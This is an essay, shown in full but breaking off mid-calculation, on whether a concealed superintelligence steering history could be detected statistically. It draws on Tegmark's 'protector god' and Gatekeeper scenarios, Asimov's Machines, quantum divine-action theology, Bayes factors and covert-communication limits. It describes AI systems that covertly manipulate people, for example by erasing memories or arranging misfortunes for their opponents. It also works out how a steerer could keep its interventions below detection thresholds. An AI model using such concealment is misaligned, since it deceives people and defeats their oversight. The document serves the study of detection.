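# Could the historical record reveal a hidden superintelligence steering events?

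## What a secretly steered history would be

A secretly steered history is a course of events that some agent has changed while concealing that it did so. Here the agent is a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task. The question is whether people living in such a history could discover the steering by studying the historical record. Philosophers, theologians and statisticians have worked on related problems, mostly with other agents in mind.

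In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "protector god", an essentially omniscient and omnipotent AI that tries to make people as happy as possible. It intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. It monitors all human activity and makes nudges too small to notice. Tegmark imagines that such an AI could have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s. It could also avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would put down to luck, or give people ideas for useful technologies in their sleep.

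A protector god lets some preventable suffering happen, because preventing all of it would make its existence too obvious. Tegmark compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park know of German submarine attacks on Allied convoys in advance but act on only a fraction of what they know, to protect their secret. The AI might also hold back human technology so that its own stays far enough ahead to keep it hidden. It therefore gives people the best history it can arrange without being noticed, which may be much worse than what it could achieve openly.

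In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four Machines direct the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices that small things have started to go wrong: World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand tons, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output at the Almaden mercury mines has dropped. The experts insist that the Machines cannot make mistakes. Byerley discovers that people at the centre of these troubles belong to the Society for Humanity, a movement hostile to the Machines, and concludes that they have been ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

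Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, reverses his conclusion. The Society's members have all suffered from these episodes. One has lost his factory to a competitor, another has walked out of his post as chief engineer of the canal, and the directors of World Steel are losing their grip on the industry. She argues that the Machines allow for disobedience in advance, so disobedience cannot explain the errors. She thinks the Machines arranged the misfortunes, each just large enough to move an opponent out of a position of influence, because they judge that humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them. Byerley has already given the steel figures to a Machine and asked what went wrong, and it replied only, "The matter admits of no explanation."

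Calvin has two advantages over a historian. She has a good *baseline*, meaning the probability an outcome would have had without intervention, because Machines that never err should produce almost no errors. She can also check the misfortunes against a list of the Machines' enemies. Even so, her case is far from proven, and when Byerley objects that she is guessing, she agrees. Byerley had the same facts and drew the opposite conclusion. The official in charge of the Eastern Region also has a mundane explanation for the trouble there. Waste has risen from about a thousandth of one percent of turnover to just under a tenth of one percent, which he attributes to a twenty-fold growth of the region's yeast industry.

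The problem would become practical if a superintelligence gained power over people and promised to leave their affairs alone. People might be unable to tell from events whether it was keeping its promise, because a run of good fortune could be due to interference or luck. If events could never settle the matter, people would have to base their trust on something else, such as knowledge of how the system works or who built it.

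### Existence, interventions and aims

A steerer has three things it might hide, and it can hide any of them without the others.

The superintelligence might hide its *existence*. Tegmark's protector god does this imperfectly, since people can still suspect that it is there. His book opens with a story about how hard such hiding can be. A company team secretly builds an AI called Prometheus and has it earn money on an online marketplace for small tasks, but the team can't take more than about a million dollars a day without attracting attention. Later the team launches a media company with Prometheus's films and credits them to fictitious suppliers in remote places, but the company does so well that outsiders start to speculate about a powerful AI. In one continuation of the story, Prometheus takes over from its makers and erases people's knowledge of it, which is how a protector god could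 come about.

A superintelligence might hide its interventions even though everybody knows that it exists. Asimov's Machines are public institutions, and their opponents attend an annual conference. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the Gatekeeper, people build an AI, perhaps after a long public argument, solely to prevent any rival superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. Everybody can know that it exists and what it is for. Yet a researcher who came close to building a rival might never learn that the Gatekeeper had stopped the work, because it could discreetly erase the progress from the researcher's computer and memory.

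Or it might hide its *aims*. Calvin supposes that the Machines are taking humanity towards whatever future is best for it, but she does not know whether that future is urban, pastoral or anarchic. She thinks the Machines keep it secret because people would resist the change and the knowledge would hurt their pride. By contrast, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Tegmark's scenarios written for the Future of Life Institute, describes a "benevolent dictator" that rules openly. Everybody knows that this AI runs society and enforces strict rules, so historians would not need to uncover its role.

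Of the three, the aims matter more to detection than one might expect. Somebody who knows what a steerer wants knows where to look.

Steering also differs from watching. An agent that observes humanity and never acts leaves history unchanged, so no study of outcomes could reveal it, and anyone looking for it would have to detect the observing itself. The zoo hypothesis, which proposes that extraterrestrials know of humanity and deliberately stay out of sight, concerns watchers of this kind. An agent can switch from watching to steering, as a Gatekeeper does when somebody makes progress towards a rival. A steerer doesn't have to be a machine inside the world. The simulation hypothesis holds that the world we observe is a computation run by someone outside it, and that person or agent could steer events too.

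### Weighing the two hypotheses

The steered hypothesis, *S*, is that some agent has changed the course of human history and concealed the fact. The alternative, the unsteered hypothesis, *U*, is that no agent has done so. *U* includes the possibility that a hidden agent watches without intervening.

The standard tool for such a comparison is the *Bayes factor*, the number of times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace it to work that the statistician Harold Jeffreys published from 1935 on, as a way to quantify the evidence for a scientific theory. (Alan Turing, the most famous of the Bletchley codebreakers, apparently called it just "the factor".) Write $y$ for the record, everything the observers have to go on. The entry *Bayes factor* in The Book of Statistical Proofs gives the rule, which in the present case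 reads

$$\frac{P(S\mid y)}{P(U\mid y)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(y\mid S)}{P(y\mid U)}.$$

The left side is the odds on steering after seeing the record. The first term on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the last term is the Bayes factor.

A coin shows how it works. Someone throws a coin a hundred times, and it is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 60% of the time. It comes up heads 60 times. Each head is 1.2 times as probable with the weighted coin as with the fair one (0.6 against 0.5), and each tail is 0.8 times as probable (0.4 against 0.5). Multiplying over all the throws gives

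$$1.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40} \approx 7.5.$$

The result is about seven and a half times more probable if somebody weighted the coin. Whether to believe that somebody did also depends on the odds one started with. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 999 on a weighted coin ends with odds of about 1 to 133, and still thinks it is probably fair. Evidence can also favor a fair coin. If the coin had come up heads 50 times, the factor would have been about 0.13, which makes the result nearly eight times more probable with the fair coin.

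The calculation depends on how the coin is weighted. Suppose the observer thinks a cheat would be equally likely to favour heads or tails. The probability of the record given cheating is then an average over both possibilities, and 60 heads yields a factor of only about 3.7. The problem is far worse with history. We must specify what a steering superintelligence wants, how much it can do and how carefully it hides before we can calculate the probability of any record. Each guess gives a different Bayes factor, and averaging over many guesses spreads the hypothesis's probability across many possible histories, leaving little for each.

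### Exact and practical indistinguishability

People who call a steerer "undetectable" can mean either of two things, and the difference between them matters a great deal.

*Exact indistinguishability* holds when both hypotheses give every possible record the same probability. The Bayes factor is then 1 whatever the record contains, so the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. More generally, Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in *Identification*, call two structures observationally equivalent if they assign the same distribution to the observations, for almost all the values that the observations could take. The encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* notes that no amount of observation consistent with the model can separate such structures.

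It is possible to change every outcome without changing any probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a hundred times out of sight, turns it over each time it lands, and only then writes down which face is up. This changes every result, but any given sequence of heads and tails had a probability of $1/2^{100}$ before the meddling and has the same probability after it, so the written results contain no trace of the change. The meddler achieves nothing by this, however, and people disagree about whether a steerer that wants something could also leave no trace.

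The example also depends on what the record includes. A camera in the room would settle the question. The claim that a steered history would be exactly indistinguishable from an unsteered one is therefore very strong, because it covers every document, fossil and instrument reading, including those nobody has yet thought to collect.

*Practical indistinguishability* is weaker. The two hypotheses predict different records, but observers lack the data, the baseline or the computing power to tell them apart. For example, in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) reported that ordinary coins depart from the textbook ideal in this way, based on 350,757 flips. Someone with a few hundred flips could not have detected the tendency. Neither could someone with millions of flips who randomized the starting side and recorded only "heads" or "tails",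 because detecting it requires comparing the side each coin started on with the side it landed on.

A steerer that acts rarely can exploit this gap. Suppose the steerer cares about one throw in a series of a thousand throws of a fair coin and forces it to land heads, and the observer doesn't know which throw it was. If $h$ throws come up heads, the Bayes factor for steering is $h/500$. For 510 heads that is 1.02, and even a thousand heads would give only 2, since this steerer forces just one of them. The observer would typically need about nine thousand such series, or nine million throws, to reach a factor of 100. If the observer knows which throw the steerer cares about in each series, seven series are enough to give a factor of 128. Heads on that throw is certain if there is a steerer and has a probability of one half if there is not, so each series doubles the odds. In Asimov's story,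 Calvin's list of the Society's members provides the same kind of information.

A missing baseline can make steering as hard to detect as missing data can. Nobody knows how often a world with nuclear weapons would get through forty years without using them, and nobody can rerun those years to find out. Limited computing power can also keep a pattern hidden. Cryptographers design modern ciphers so that encrypted text looks like random noise. A fixed rule produces the text from the message and the key, so someone with unlimited time could find a pattern in it, but no known efficient method can. A superintelligence might hide its interventions in a similar way.

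There are four competing views on how this applies to human history. The first is that a careful steerer would leave no trace, because it could work entirely through events that would pass for chance. This resembles noninterventionist divine action, the theological proposal that God settles what natural law leaves open and so breaks no law. The second is that a steerer that changes outcomes to suit its aims must also change how often things happen, and that enough data would show it. The third is that history already provides the evidence against at least a *benevolent* steerer, since it contains too many catastrophes that such an agent would have prevented. Finally, some would set aside an undetectable steerer because a hypothesis that no observation could ever bear on doesn't help explain what happened.

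## The view that a careful steerer would leave no trace

Many events depend on small things that nobody records. A steerer that worked only through these would not have to break a law of nature, and each of its interventions would look like ordinary luck. A steerer that could edit records or memories would have a cruder way to hide. Theologians worked out the most careful version of this idea in the twentieth century. They wanted to explain how God could respond to events in a world that runs by natural law, which had little to do with concealment. Russell (2009), in *Quantum Physics and the Theology of Non‐Interventionist Objective Divine Action*, objects to having God suspend the laws, because this would set God's special acts against the regular action by which God keeps nature going. His alternative is noninterventionist divine action, which works only through what the laws leave open.

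### Choosing what natural law leaves open

This kind of action is possible only if nature leaves some events undetermined and those events sometimes affect what happens next (Tracy 2015, *Special Divine Action and Natural Science*). The main candidates are the events described by quantum mechanics, the physical theory of atoms and their parts.

Consider a radioactive atom with an even chance of decaying in the next hour. Physicists describe it with a *wavefunction*, a mathematical expression that combines the two possibilities, decayed and intact. As long as nothing measures the atom, the wavefunction changes smoothly and predictably, following the Schrödinger equation. A measurement finds the atom in one state or the other, and on the standard reading the wavefunction then "collapses" to that state. In symbols,

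$$\psi=\sum_k c_k\psi_k \;\longrightarrow\; \psi_j \quad\text{with probability } |c_j|^2,$$

where the $\psi_k$ are the possible results and the $c_k$ are their weights. The weights fix the probability of each result, but nothing in the theory picks the result itself. On an indeterministic interpretation, a better-informed physicist could not have predicted it either, because there was nothing more to know.

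Saunders (2000), in *Does God Cheat at Dice?*, traces much of the work on divine action in quantum events to William Pollard, an Episcopal priest who had been a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project. Pollard argued in 1958 that God settles every quantum event. He thought even a miracle such as the Israelites' escape from Egypt was an extremely improbable combination of accidents that violated no law of nature. Nancey Murphy also thinks God acts in every quantum event. In her view, each particle has a range of possible behaviours, and God chooses which one it shows at a given moment, within limits that keep the world orderly. Thomas Tracy has explored a version in which God settles only some events, those with large-scale consequences, and leaves the overall frequencies as quantum theory predicts. Russell agrees with Murphy that God acts in every quantum event, but adds that God sometimes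 picks one result over another because it promotes life.

Keith Ward insists most strongly that the world must have such openings. He argues that God can act only if physical causes are not sufficient to explain everything that happens. God could then settle particular events without violating any law, and such action would not "be detectable by scientific methods". Saunders, who rejects the whole programme, calls this statement perfectly correct.

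Scientists look for natural causes, and on the indeterministic reading, nothing in nature causes the atom to decay in this hour instead of the next. A physicist's account of the decay is therefore complete whether or not God chose when it happened. Russell concludes that God's action is hidden from science in principle. He adds that God would be realizing a possibility the atom already had, not pushing it with an extra force.

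This is a good argument about single events, because nobody could discover the steering by examining one decay, however closely. But it doesn't cover patterns across many events. A gambler can notice that a die lands on six too often without knowing why any particular throw did.

A superintelligence is also in a weaker position than God. It could build machines that respond to quantum events, but on the standard theory it could not choose how those events turn out. (Someone running a simulation perhaps could.) It would have to use ordinary physical causes that are too small or too scattered for people to record. The theologians' argument still works if "undetermined" is replaced with "unrecorded", but an unrecorded cause still existed, and a better instrument might have detected it.

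### Saunders's four mechanisms

Saunders complains that theologians seldom say what God would do to a quantum system, and he works through four possibilities. His example is Schrödinger's cat, which sits in a closed box with a device that kills it if an atom decays. Before any measurement, the wavefunction combines a living cat with a dead one.

God might alter the wavefunction before the measurement by adding a third possibility that God wants. This would still be an intervention, because the Schrödinger equation does not allow new possibilities to appear suddenly. It would also be unreliable, since chance would still decide among the three. Saunders finds this proposal unsatisfactory.

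God might make a measurement before anyone else does, so that the cat is already definitely alive or dead when somebody opens the box. Saunders calls this highly unsatisfactory too. Experimenters get the statistics they would expect if nothing had measured the system in the meantime. A measurement also requires a physical interaction, which people could in principle observe. And God would choose only when a measurement happens, not how it turns out. An agent that worked this way would make a poor secret steerer, because an early measurement destroys the interference pattern that electrons otherwise form after passing through two slits, and physicists know how to look for that.

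God might instead change the probabilities, if necessary to certainty. Since the wavefunction already fixes them as $|c_j|^2$, God would have to change them without changing the wavefunction. Saunders allows that this has some promise if the probabilities are real tendencies in the atom that exist before any result, but he finds it very unclear how orthodox quantum theory could accommodate it.

The remaining possibility is that God controls the result and ignores the probabilities. Saunders sees no specific technical problem with this, but it commits the theologian to the view that the probabilities only summarize how results come out over many trials. He also thinks God could do it only now and then, because a God who settled every result while letting people's probabilistic predictions come true would be deceiving them. *Divine Action and Quantum Theory* (Tracy, 2000), a reply to Saunders,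 agrees that only this possibility, of the four, preserves the lawful relations quantum theory describes.

Saunders nevertheless ends by calling the theology of quantum divine action "theologically and scientifically untenable". Much of his case is that a God who has to wait for measurements, and can act only where they occur, falls far short of the God of the Bible. Tracy answers that God acts first of all as creator of the laws of nature, so providence need not depend on quantum events alone. Neither point matters much for a secret steerer, which could be limited in these ways. Saunders even remarks that if God did act through quantum mechanics, it would most likely be through some combination of the four that kept the purpose hidden. But his objection about scale applies to any agent that works through tiny changes.

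### From a small choice to a large event

Saunders imagines God wanting to destroy the dinosaurs with an asteroid that would otherwise just have skimmed the Earth's atmosphere. Steering it with quantum adjustments alone would take about three million years, according to a calculation he takes from David Jones. Saunders infers that God would have had to begin long before the dinosaurs evolved, but this is mistaken, because dinosaurs had existed for well over a hundred million years when the asteroid struck. Even so, three million years is discouragingly long, about ten times as long as our species has existed.

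The steerer therefore needs an amplifier, something that turns a tiny difference into a large one. A Geiger counter turns the decay of one atom into an audible click, and Russell mentions that an animal's eye can respond to a single photon. Tracy cites the physicist Alastair Rae's point that a cosmic ray particle has many possible paths, only some of which damage a gene, and that the organism's descendants may carry the resulting mutation for generations. The haemophilia mutation in Queen Victoria's family probably first arose in Victoria or her father, and nobody could now find out whether some agent had chosen it. Her great-grandson Alexei, the heir to the Russian throne, inherited the disease, and his illness brought Rasputin into the imperial household.

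The more general amplifier is *chaos*. In a chaotic system, the gap between two almost identical starting states keeps doubling. If the gap is $\delta_0$ at the start and doubles in time $T$, then after time $t$ it is

$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\,2^{t/T},$$

until it is as large as the system allows. Suppose that some system doubles its gaps every day. A displacement of one nanometre, the width of a few atoms, will exceed a kilometre after forty days.

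Saunders thinks that quantum divine action has no credibility unless chaos amplifies quantum events. Whether quantum events can set off chaotic growth is unsettled, because the Schrödinger equation lacks the sensitivity to starting conditions that defines chaos, and physicists do not fully understand how chaotic behaviour emerges from it. Tracy largely accepts this caution. Russell replies that eyes and mutations amplify quantum events without chaos. A superintelligence could avoid the difficulty because it would start with small ordinary disturbances rather than quantum ones.

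Chaos also limits foresight, by the same formula. If the steerer's knowledge of the starting state is wrong by a nanometre, its forecast will be wrong by a kilometre after forty days. To forecast eighty days ahead with the same accuracy, it would have to know the starting positions to less than a millionth of the width of a proton, which is unrealistic even for a superintelligence. More intelligence would help little, because even measurements a million times more precise would extend the forecast by only about twenty days.

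Chaos doesn't make steering impossible, because the steerer's push and its error grow at the same rate, so a push that starts out larger than the error stays larger. Suppose a steerer knows every position to within a nanometre, human observers know them only to within a millimetre, and the steerer pushes something by a micrometre. This push is a thousand times too small for the observers to notice and a thousand times larger than the steerer's own error. After thirty days it has moved the outcome by about a kilometre, and the steerer can predict the result to within about a metre. The observers' forecast was off by a thousand kilometres anyway, so they see nothing odd. In real systems, pushes and errors don't grow at one steady rate, but a steerer must still know the relevant part of the world better than its observers do, and keep its pushes larger than its own error and smaller than theirs.

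The size of the push also depends on its timing. With ten days left, moving the outcome by a kilometre takes a push of about a metre, which somebody might see. An earlier push can be tiny, and so easier to hide, but the steerer has to predict further ahead. It could avoid long-range prediction by watching and correcting the course every few days, but it would then have to intervene far more often.

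A hidden steerer would need to know more than the present physical state of the world. A machine might need little more than a good knowledge of Hitler's arteries to give him a stroke in the 1930s, as in Tegmark's example. To know that his death would make things better, it would have to predict who would replace him and how other governments would respond. It would also have to allow for future chance events. If some of these are truly undetermined, it could not predict them even with complete knowledge of the present.

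Arthur Peacocke, a theologian who rejected the quantum proposals, thought that even God would face this problem. Counterbalance's *Criticisms of Quantum-Based Proposals on Divine Action*, an extract from a 1999 book by Christopher Southgate, reports his view that God could not logically have the knowledge needed to determine the precise result of a quantum event. Russell answers that God knows which result will occur because God causes it. This works for an agent that settles every event, but an agent that settles only a few doesn't know how the rest will turn out, and a later chance event may undo its work. Russell also suggests that God may know the future directly instead of predicting it, which a machine cannot do.

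### Keeping the statistics right

Southgate reports that Peacocke also objected that if God altered one quantum event, God would have to alter many others to keep the change from showing in the observed statistics.

Saunders borrows an analogy from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A giant cannot see individual people, only crowds of a million or more. The giant notices that London is fuller by day than by night, but cannot tell that Dr Dixon is ill in bed today and has missed his train. On another day Dr Watts is ill instead, and the total is the same. Now suppose that an agent wants Dr Dixon at home on a particular Tuesday and makes him ill. One more person than usual is absent, so the agent must cure somebody else to restore the total. In Peacocke's view, God would have to compensate in this way after every intervention.

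For a single intervention the worry is mistaken. Take a million atoms, each with an even chance of decaying within the hour. On average half a million will decay, but the number varies from one trial to the next, with a standard deviation of 500. Forcing one chosen atom to decay raises the expected number by only a half. Nobody could notice such a change, so there is nothing to compensate for. The objection becomes serious when an agent intervenes often and always in the same direction, or when the events it alters belong to some small class that people count carefully. (How much steering the ordinary scatter can hide is a matter for the view that changed outcomes must show in the statistics.)

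Compensation can even reveal the steerer if it preserves the average but not the scatter. Suppose the steerer controls half of the million atoms and makes exactly half of those decay. The average is unchanged, but the standard deviation falls from 500 to about 354, and an observer who repeated the count often enough would find that the totals varied too little.

Tracy's reply to Saunders's charge of deception also applies to this objection. He argues that quantum probabilities relate a system's earlier state to the measured result, and that this relation holds whether God determines all, some or none of the results. He is right that choosing results does not by itself disturb the statistics, just as turning over every fair coin after it lands does not. But the statistics are undisturbed only if the choices, taken together, follow the frequencies that chance would have produced. An agent that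 prefers one result to another has a reason to depart from those frequencies, and Tracy does not show how it could regularly act on that preference without doing so.

Pollard would have rejected the demand for compensation. He held that providence appears in single events, not in repeated trials to which anyone could assign probabilities. The escape from Egypt happened only once, but historians can still group unique events into classes, such as escapes or assassination attempts, and ask whether the class as a whole turned out as they would expect.

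A steerer could hide more easily under Russell's view, in which God settles every quantum event. God could arrange the whole sequence at once, placing the desired results and distributing the rest as chance would, without having to correct the statistics of events left undisturbed. People would have no undisturbed events for comparison, because the frequencies in their textbooks would already include God's choices. Saunders quotes an earlier paper in which Russell accepts that on this view "we really do not know what the world would be like without God's action".

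An agent with that degree of control settles everything, so it is no longer steering a history that would otherwise have unfolded without it. Tracy discusses this problem under the name *occasionalism*, the doctrine that God is the only real cause and created things do nothing themselves. Most people who wonder about a secret superintelligence imagine something that intervenes occasionally in a world it did not make. Such a steerer leaves some events untouched, and observers can learn from those events what chance normally looks like.

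Peterson and Peters (2025), in *Holistic Determinism and God's Action in Nature's World*, ask whether God could still act without intervening under David Bohm's version of quantum theory, in which hidden variables determine every result and events look random only because we don't know them. They concede that overriding the hidden variables would be intervention, and suggest that God acts on the universe as a whole, with effects on its parts. A hidden steerer has less reason to avoid breaking natural laws. Bohm's theory reproduces the ordinary quantum statistics, so an agent that broke a law by shifting the hidden variables would leave no statistical trace as long as it preserved those statistics.

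*Quantum Theology Beyond Copenhagen*, an article by a condensed-matter physicist who is also a theist, criticizes Russell and his allies for relying on the Copenhagen interpretation, the family of indeterministic readings associated with Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. In the textbook formalism, collapse is a postulate with no underlying mechanism, so the article finds nowhere for God to influence the result and concludes that God's action seems to vanish. This is a problem for explaining how God acts, but it doesn't help anyone detect God's action because, as the article also notes, experiments cannot readily distinguish the rival interpretations.

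### A parallel in watermarked text

Cryptography provides a precise example of how deliberate choices can replace chance undetected. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then drawing one at random. A developer who wants to recognize the text later can replace the random draws with draws that depend on a secret key. The text then carries a *watermark*, which is undetectable if people without the key cannot tell marked text from unmarked text.

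Suppose that at thirty places in an essay the model is equally likely to write either of two words, such as "fast" or "quick". The key is a list of thirty random digits, each 0 or 1, and the model writes the first word of the pair for a 0 and the second for a 1. For a single output, this watermark achieves exact indistinguishability, because to somebody without the key every possible essay is as probable as it would be without the watermark. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and no amount of computing power will help them detect the watermark. Somebody who has the key can check all thirty choices against it, and an unmarked essay would match by luck only about once in a billion times.

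This stops working when the model keeps writing. If it uses the same thirty digits for every essay, a reader who compares several essays will see the same pattern of choices in each. The developer could keep adding fresh digits, but the key would have to grow as fast as the text. In practice, the developer would use a cryptographic formula to stretch a short key, say 256 binary digits, into an endless stream. The $2^{256}$ possible keys produce at most $2^{256}$ streams, but a thousand choices between two words can come out in $2^{1000}$ ways, so almost none of those ways fit any key. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew the formula could try every key, find one that fits, and be practically certain that the text carries a watermark.

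No real observer could do that, because $2^{256}$ is about $10^{77}$. Nobody knows an efficient shortcut for a well-designed formula either, although nobody has proved that none exists. Across many outputs, therefore, the distributions of marked and unmarked text differ a great deal, but nobody without the key can find the difference in any feasible amount of time. A steerer could get the same computational protection by letting a secret formula make choices that people attribute to chance.

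The parallel with watermarking fails because a steerer cares which outcome occurs. A watermark's key decides between "fast" and "quick", but over all possible keys each word comes up as often as it would by chance, and the developer doesn't mind which one appears. A steerer that prefers peace to war has to make peace more probable than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a certain kind of crisis would end peacefully half the time without interference, and the steerer makes sure that it always does. Each peaceful ending then doubles the odds of steering for anyone who knows the baseline. Encryption can't remove this evidence, because it lies in the outcomes themselves.

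The steerer can still trade one event for another. If bombs of a certain make fail one time in ten, a steerer could make a bomb fail when its target is somebody it wants to protect, and make another bomb, which would have failed, go off in an empty field. The overall failure rate would stay at one in ten, and an engineer who studied it would find nothing wrong. But bombs aimed at the people the steerer wants to protect would fail more often, and a historian who guessed who those people were could count those failures separately.

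## The view that changed outcomes must show in the statistics

A steerer that acts on its preferences changes the probability of some outcomes, and this leaves statistical evidence. The evidence may be far too weak for anyone to use, but mathematicians can say exactly when it exists and roughly how much of it an observer needs to detect the steering.

### From one outcome to a whole history

Suppose an outcome would have probability $p$ without interference, and a steerer raises this to $q$. If the outcome occurs, the Bayes factor for steering is $q/p$. If it does not, the factor is $(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is less than 1. For example, if a steerer raises a peace conference's chance of success from 50% to 80%, a success multiplies the odds on steering by 1.6 and a failure multiplies them by 0.4.

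A steerer will therefore sometimes be lucky and leave a record that counts against its own existence. It cannot expect to be lucky on average. In a steered history the outcome occurs with probability $q$, so the average logarithm of the Bayes factor is

$$d(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This quantity is the *relative entropy* of the event, and for the conference it is about 0.19. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two probability distributions are the same. This result is *Gibbs' inequality*, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) states in its general form. So if there is a steerer and $q$ differs from $p$ at all, the event will on average count in favour of steering.

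The conference is only a small part of the record. Write $D(S\,\|\,U)$ for the relative entropy between the steered and unsteered hypotheses over everything that observers record. It splits into two parts, the relative entropy of the conference's outcome and the average relative entropy of everything else once that outcome is known. Neither part can be negative, so

$$D(S\,\|\,U)\;\ge\; d(q\,\|\,p).$$

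Throwing away data can never make two hypotheses easier to tell apart, so the whole historical record must separate them at least as well as any one event in it. The general result is called the *data-processing inequality*, and *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) proves it. It is part of the basic theory of information measures, which textbooks such as Polyanskiy and Wu's *Information Theory* (2023) cover first. Physicists rely on the same step. In *Inferring entropy production in many-body systems using nonequilibrium maximum entropy* (2025), the whole record corresponds to the complete trajectory of a physical system, and the single event to a few quantities measured along the way.

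Exact indistinguishability requires the divergence $D(S\,\|\,U)$ to be zero, which is impossible if the steerer changes the probability of anything observers record. Altering the rest of the record cannot reduce the divergence this change creates. This sharpens Peacocke's worry that God would have to compensate for every intervention, because compensation can restore an overall total without restoring the probability of the event that was changed. The meddler who turns over every fair coin remains undetectable only because each face was equally probable before and after.

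Cryptographers also use relative entropy to measure how well a message is hidden. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the search for a message concealed in an innocent-looking text as a choice between two hypotheses. It shows that the relative entropy between altered and unaltered texts limits how well any detector can perform. A small relative entropy therefore protects a steerer from a rival superintelligence as well as from a historian.

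The argument overlooks what observers know about the steerer's aims. Suppose that a certain kind of crisis ends peacefully half the time without steering, and that a steerer with complete control might want either peace or war. If observers think these aims equally likely, their probability of peace given steering is also one half, so a single crisis gives them no evidence either way. Ten peaceful crises in a row would be strong evidence of steering. If the steerer's aim never changes, that record has a probability of one half with steering and 1 in 1,024 without it, which makes it 512 times as likely with steering. If observers knew that the steerer wanted peace, the factor would be 1,024, only twice as large.

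A steerer whose aims changed from one crisis to the next, for reasons nobody could guess, would be much harder to detect. Any sequence of peace and war would be as probable with it as without it, as with the watermark whose key nobody else has. The inequality still applies for somebody who knows the reasons, but for everybody else $q$ has to be the outcome's probability averaged over everything the steerer might want, which can equal $p$.

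### How weak the evidence can be

Suppose that the world passes through twenty crises, each with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a steerer would have prevented every catastrophe. If all twenty end safely, the Bayes factor is

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{20}\approx 8.2.$$

The 10% risk per crisis is an invented figure, and the rest is arithmetic. An unsteered world would get through all twenty crises about 12% of the time. So even if a steerer controlled every crisis, an observer who began with odds of 1 to 999 that it existed would end with odds of only about 1 to 121. This observer would need to see 66 safe crises in a row to reach even odds. If the steerer merely halves the risk, twenty safe crises multiply the observer's starting odds by about 3.

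The factor from a single event cannot exceed $1/p$, because $q$ cannot exceed 1. If the outcome already had an even chance, complete control over it yields a factor of at most 2. A steerer that wants to stay hidden should therefore act when events are finely balanced and avoid causing outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely. It must then wait for such moments or create them through earlier interventions, which may leave evidence of their own.

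Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Let $r$ be the ordinary failure rate and $s$ the rate under steering. Consider a test that falsely reports steering in 5% of unsteered histories and detects real steering in 80% of steered ones. If the observers know $r$, the standard approximation for the number of comparable events they need is

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{r(1-r)}+0.842\sqrt{s(1-s)}}{r-s}\right)^2.$$

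With $r=0.10$ and $s=0.09$, this comes to about 5,400 events. Bigger reductions from the same 10% baseline are far easier to find:

| Failure rate under steering | Comparable events needed |
|---|---|
| 9% | about 5,400 |
| 8% | about 1,300 |
| 5% | about 180 |
| 0% | 29, all without failure |

These numbers are illustrative arithmetic (the last row uses exact probabilities). They assume that the events are independent, so that one crisis does not make the next more or less dangerous. At a failure rate of 9%, each event multiplies the odds in favor of steering by only about 1.0006 on average, and historians do not have a list of 5,400 nuclear crises to examine. A steerer that cut deaths from aircraft accidents or among hospital patients by a tenth would run a real risk of detection, because there have been thousands of such accidents and millions of hospital admissions.

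*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes a limit of this kind for secret radio messages. Alice wants to send a message to Bob while Willie, a warden, listens for any transmission. Willie hears random noise whether or not she transmits. If he knows the average noise power, he can add up the power he receives over $n$ observations and compare the total with what he expects from noise alone. The random variation in that total grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the total extra power Alice can hide grows only at about that rate. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that a sender who stays within the limit can keep Willie's combined rate of false alarms and misses as close as she likes to what he would get by guessing. It also proves that if she keeps exceeding the limit,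 either Willie will catch her in the long run or her message will be garbled.

The same square root limits how many disasters a steerer can prevent without being noticed. Ten thousand incidents with a 10% failure rate produce 1,000 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A steerer that prevents 30 of these failures shifts the total by one standard deviation, which few people would find suspicious. Over a million incidents the standard deviation is 300, so it could prevent 300 failures at the same risk of detection. This is only ten times as many failures prevented over a hundred times as many incidents, so the share it can safely prevent falls from 3% to 0.3%. On this reasoning, a steerer that prevents a constant share of failures must eventually become visible.

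Bash and colleagues also identify cases where the limit fails. A sender who knows an innocent document's statistics completely can replace a fixed share of it without detection, because the altered version has the same statistics as the original. Like the watermark, this doesn't help a steerer that wants fewer wars. A much more useful exception occurs when the strength of the noise varies unpredictably. Willie then has no constant baseline, and Alice can transmit at a steady rate for as long as she likes. She also benefits if Willie doesn't know when to listen, because he has to search a long period of noise for a short transmission.

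History is closer to the case with the varying noise. Suppose observers know only that the natural failure rate is between 8% and 12%. If a steerer cuts the rate from 11% to 9%, they will never detect it, even with a billion cases, because they will measure 9% very precisely and have no reason to think it unnatural.

### Luck concentrated where the stakes are high

A steerer can try to escape the square-root limit by letting a harmless thing fail for every serious failure it prevents, as in the example of the bombs. The total number of failures then stays at its expected level however long the steering continues, but fewer of them are serious than chance would produce. Observers can look for this pattern without knowing the natural failure rate, by comparing serious incidents with harmless ones.

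Suppose that engineers have records of 100 incidents in which a safety device might have failed. Ten were grave, in the sense that a failure would have killed many people. The device failed ten times in all, and none of the failures was in a grave incident. If the ten failures fell at random among the incidents, the first would miss the grave ones with probability 90/100, the next with probability 89/99, and so on down to 81/91 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives

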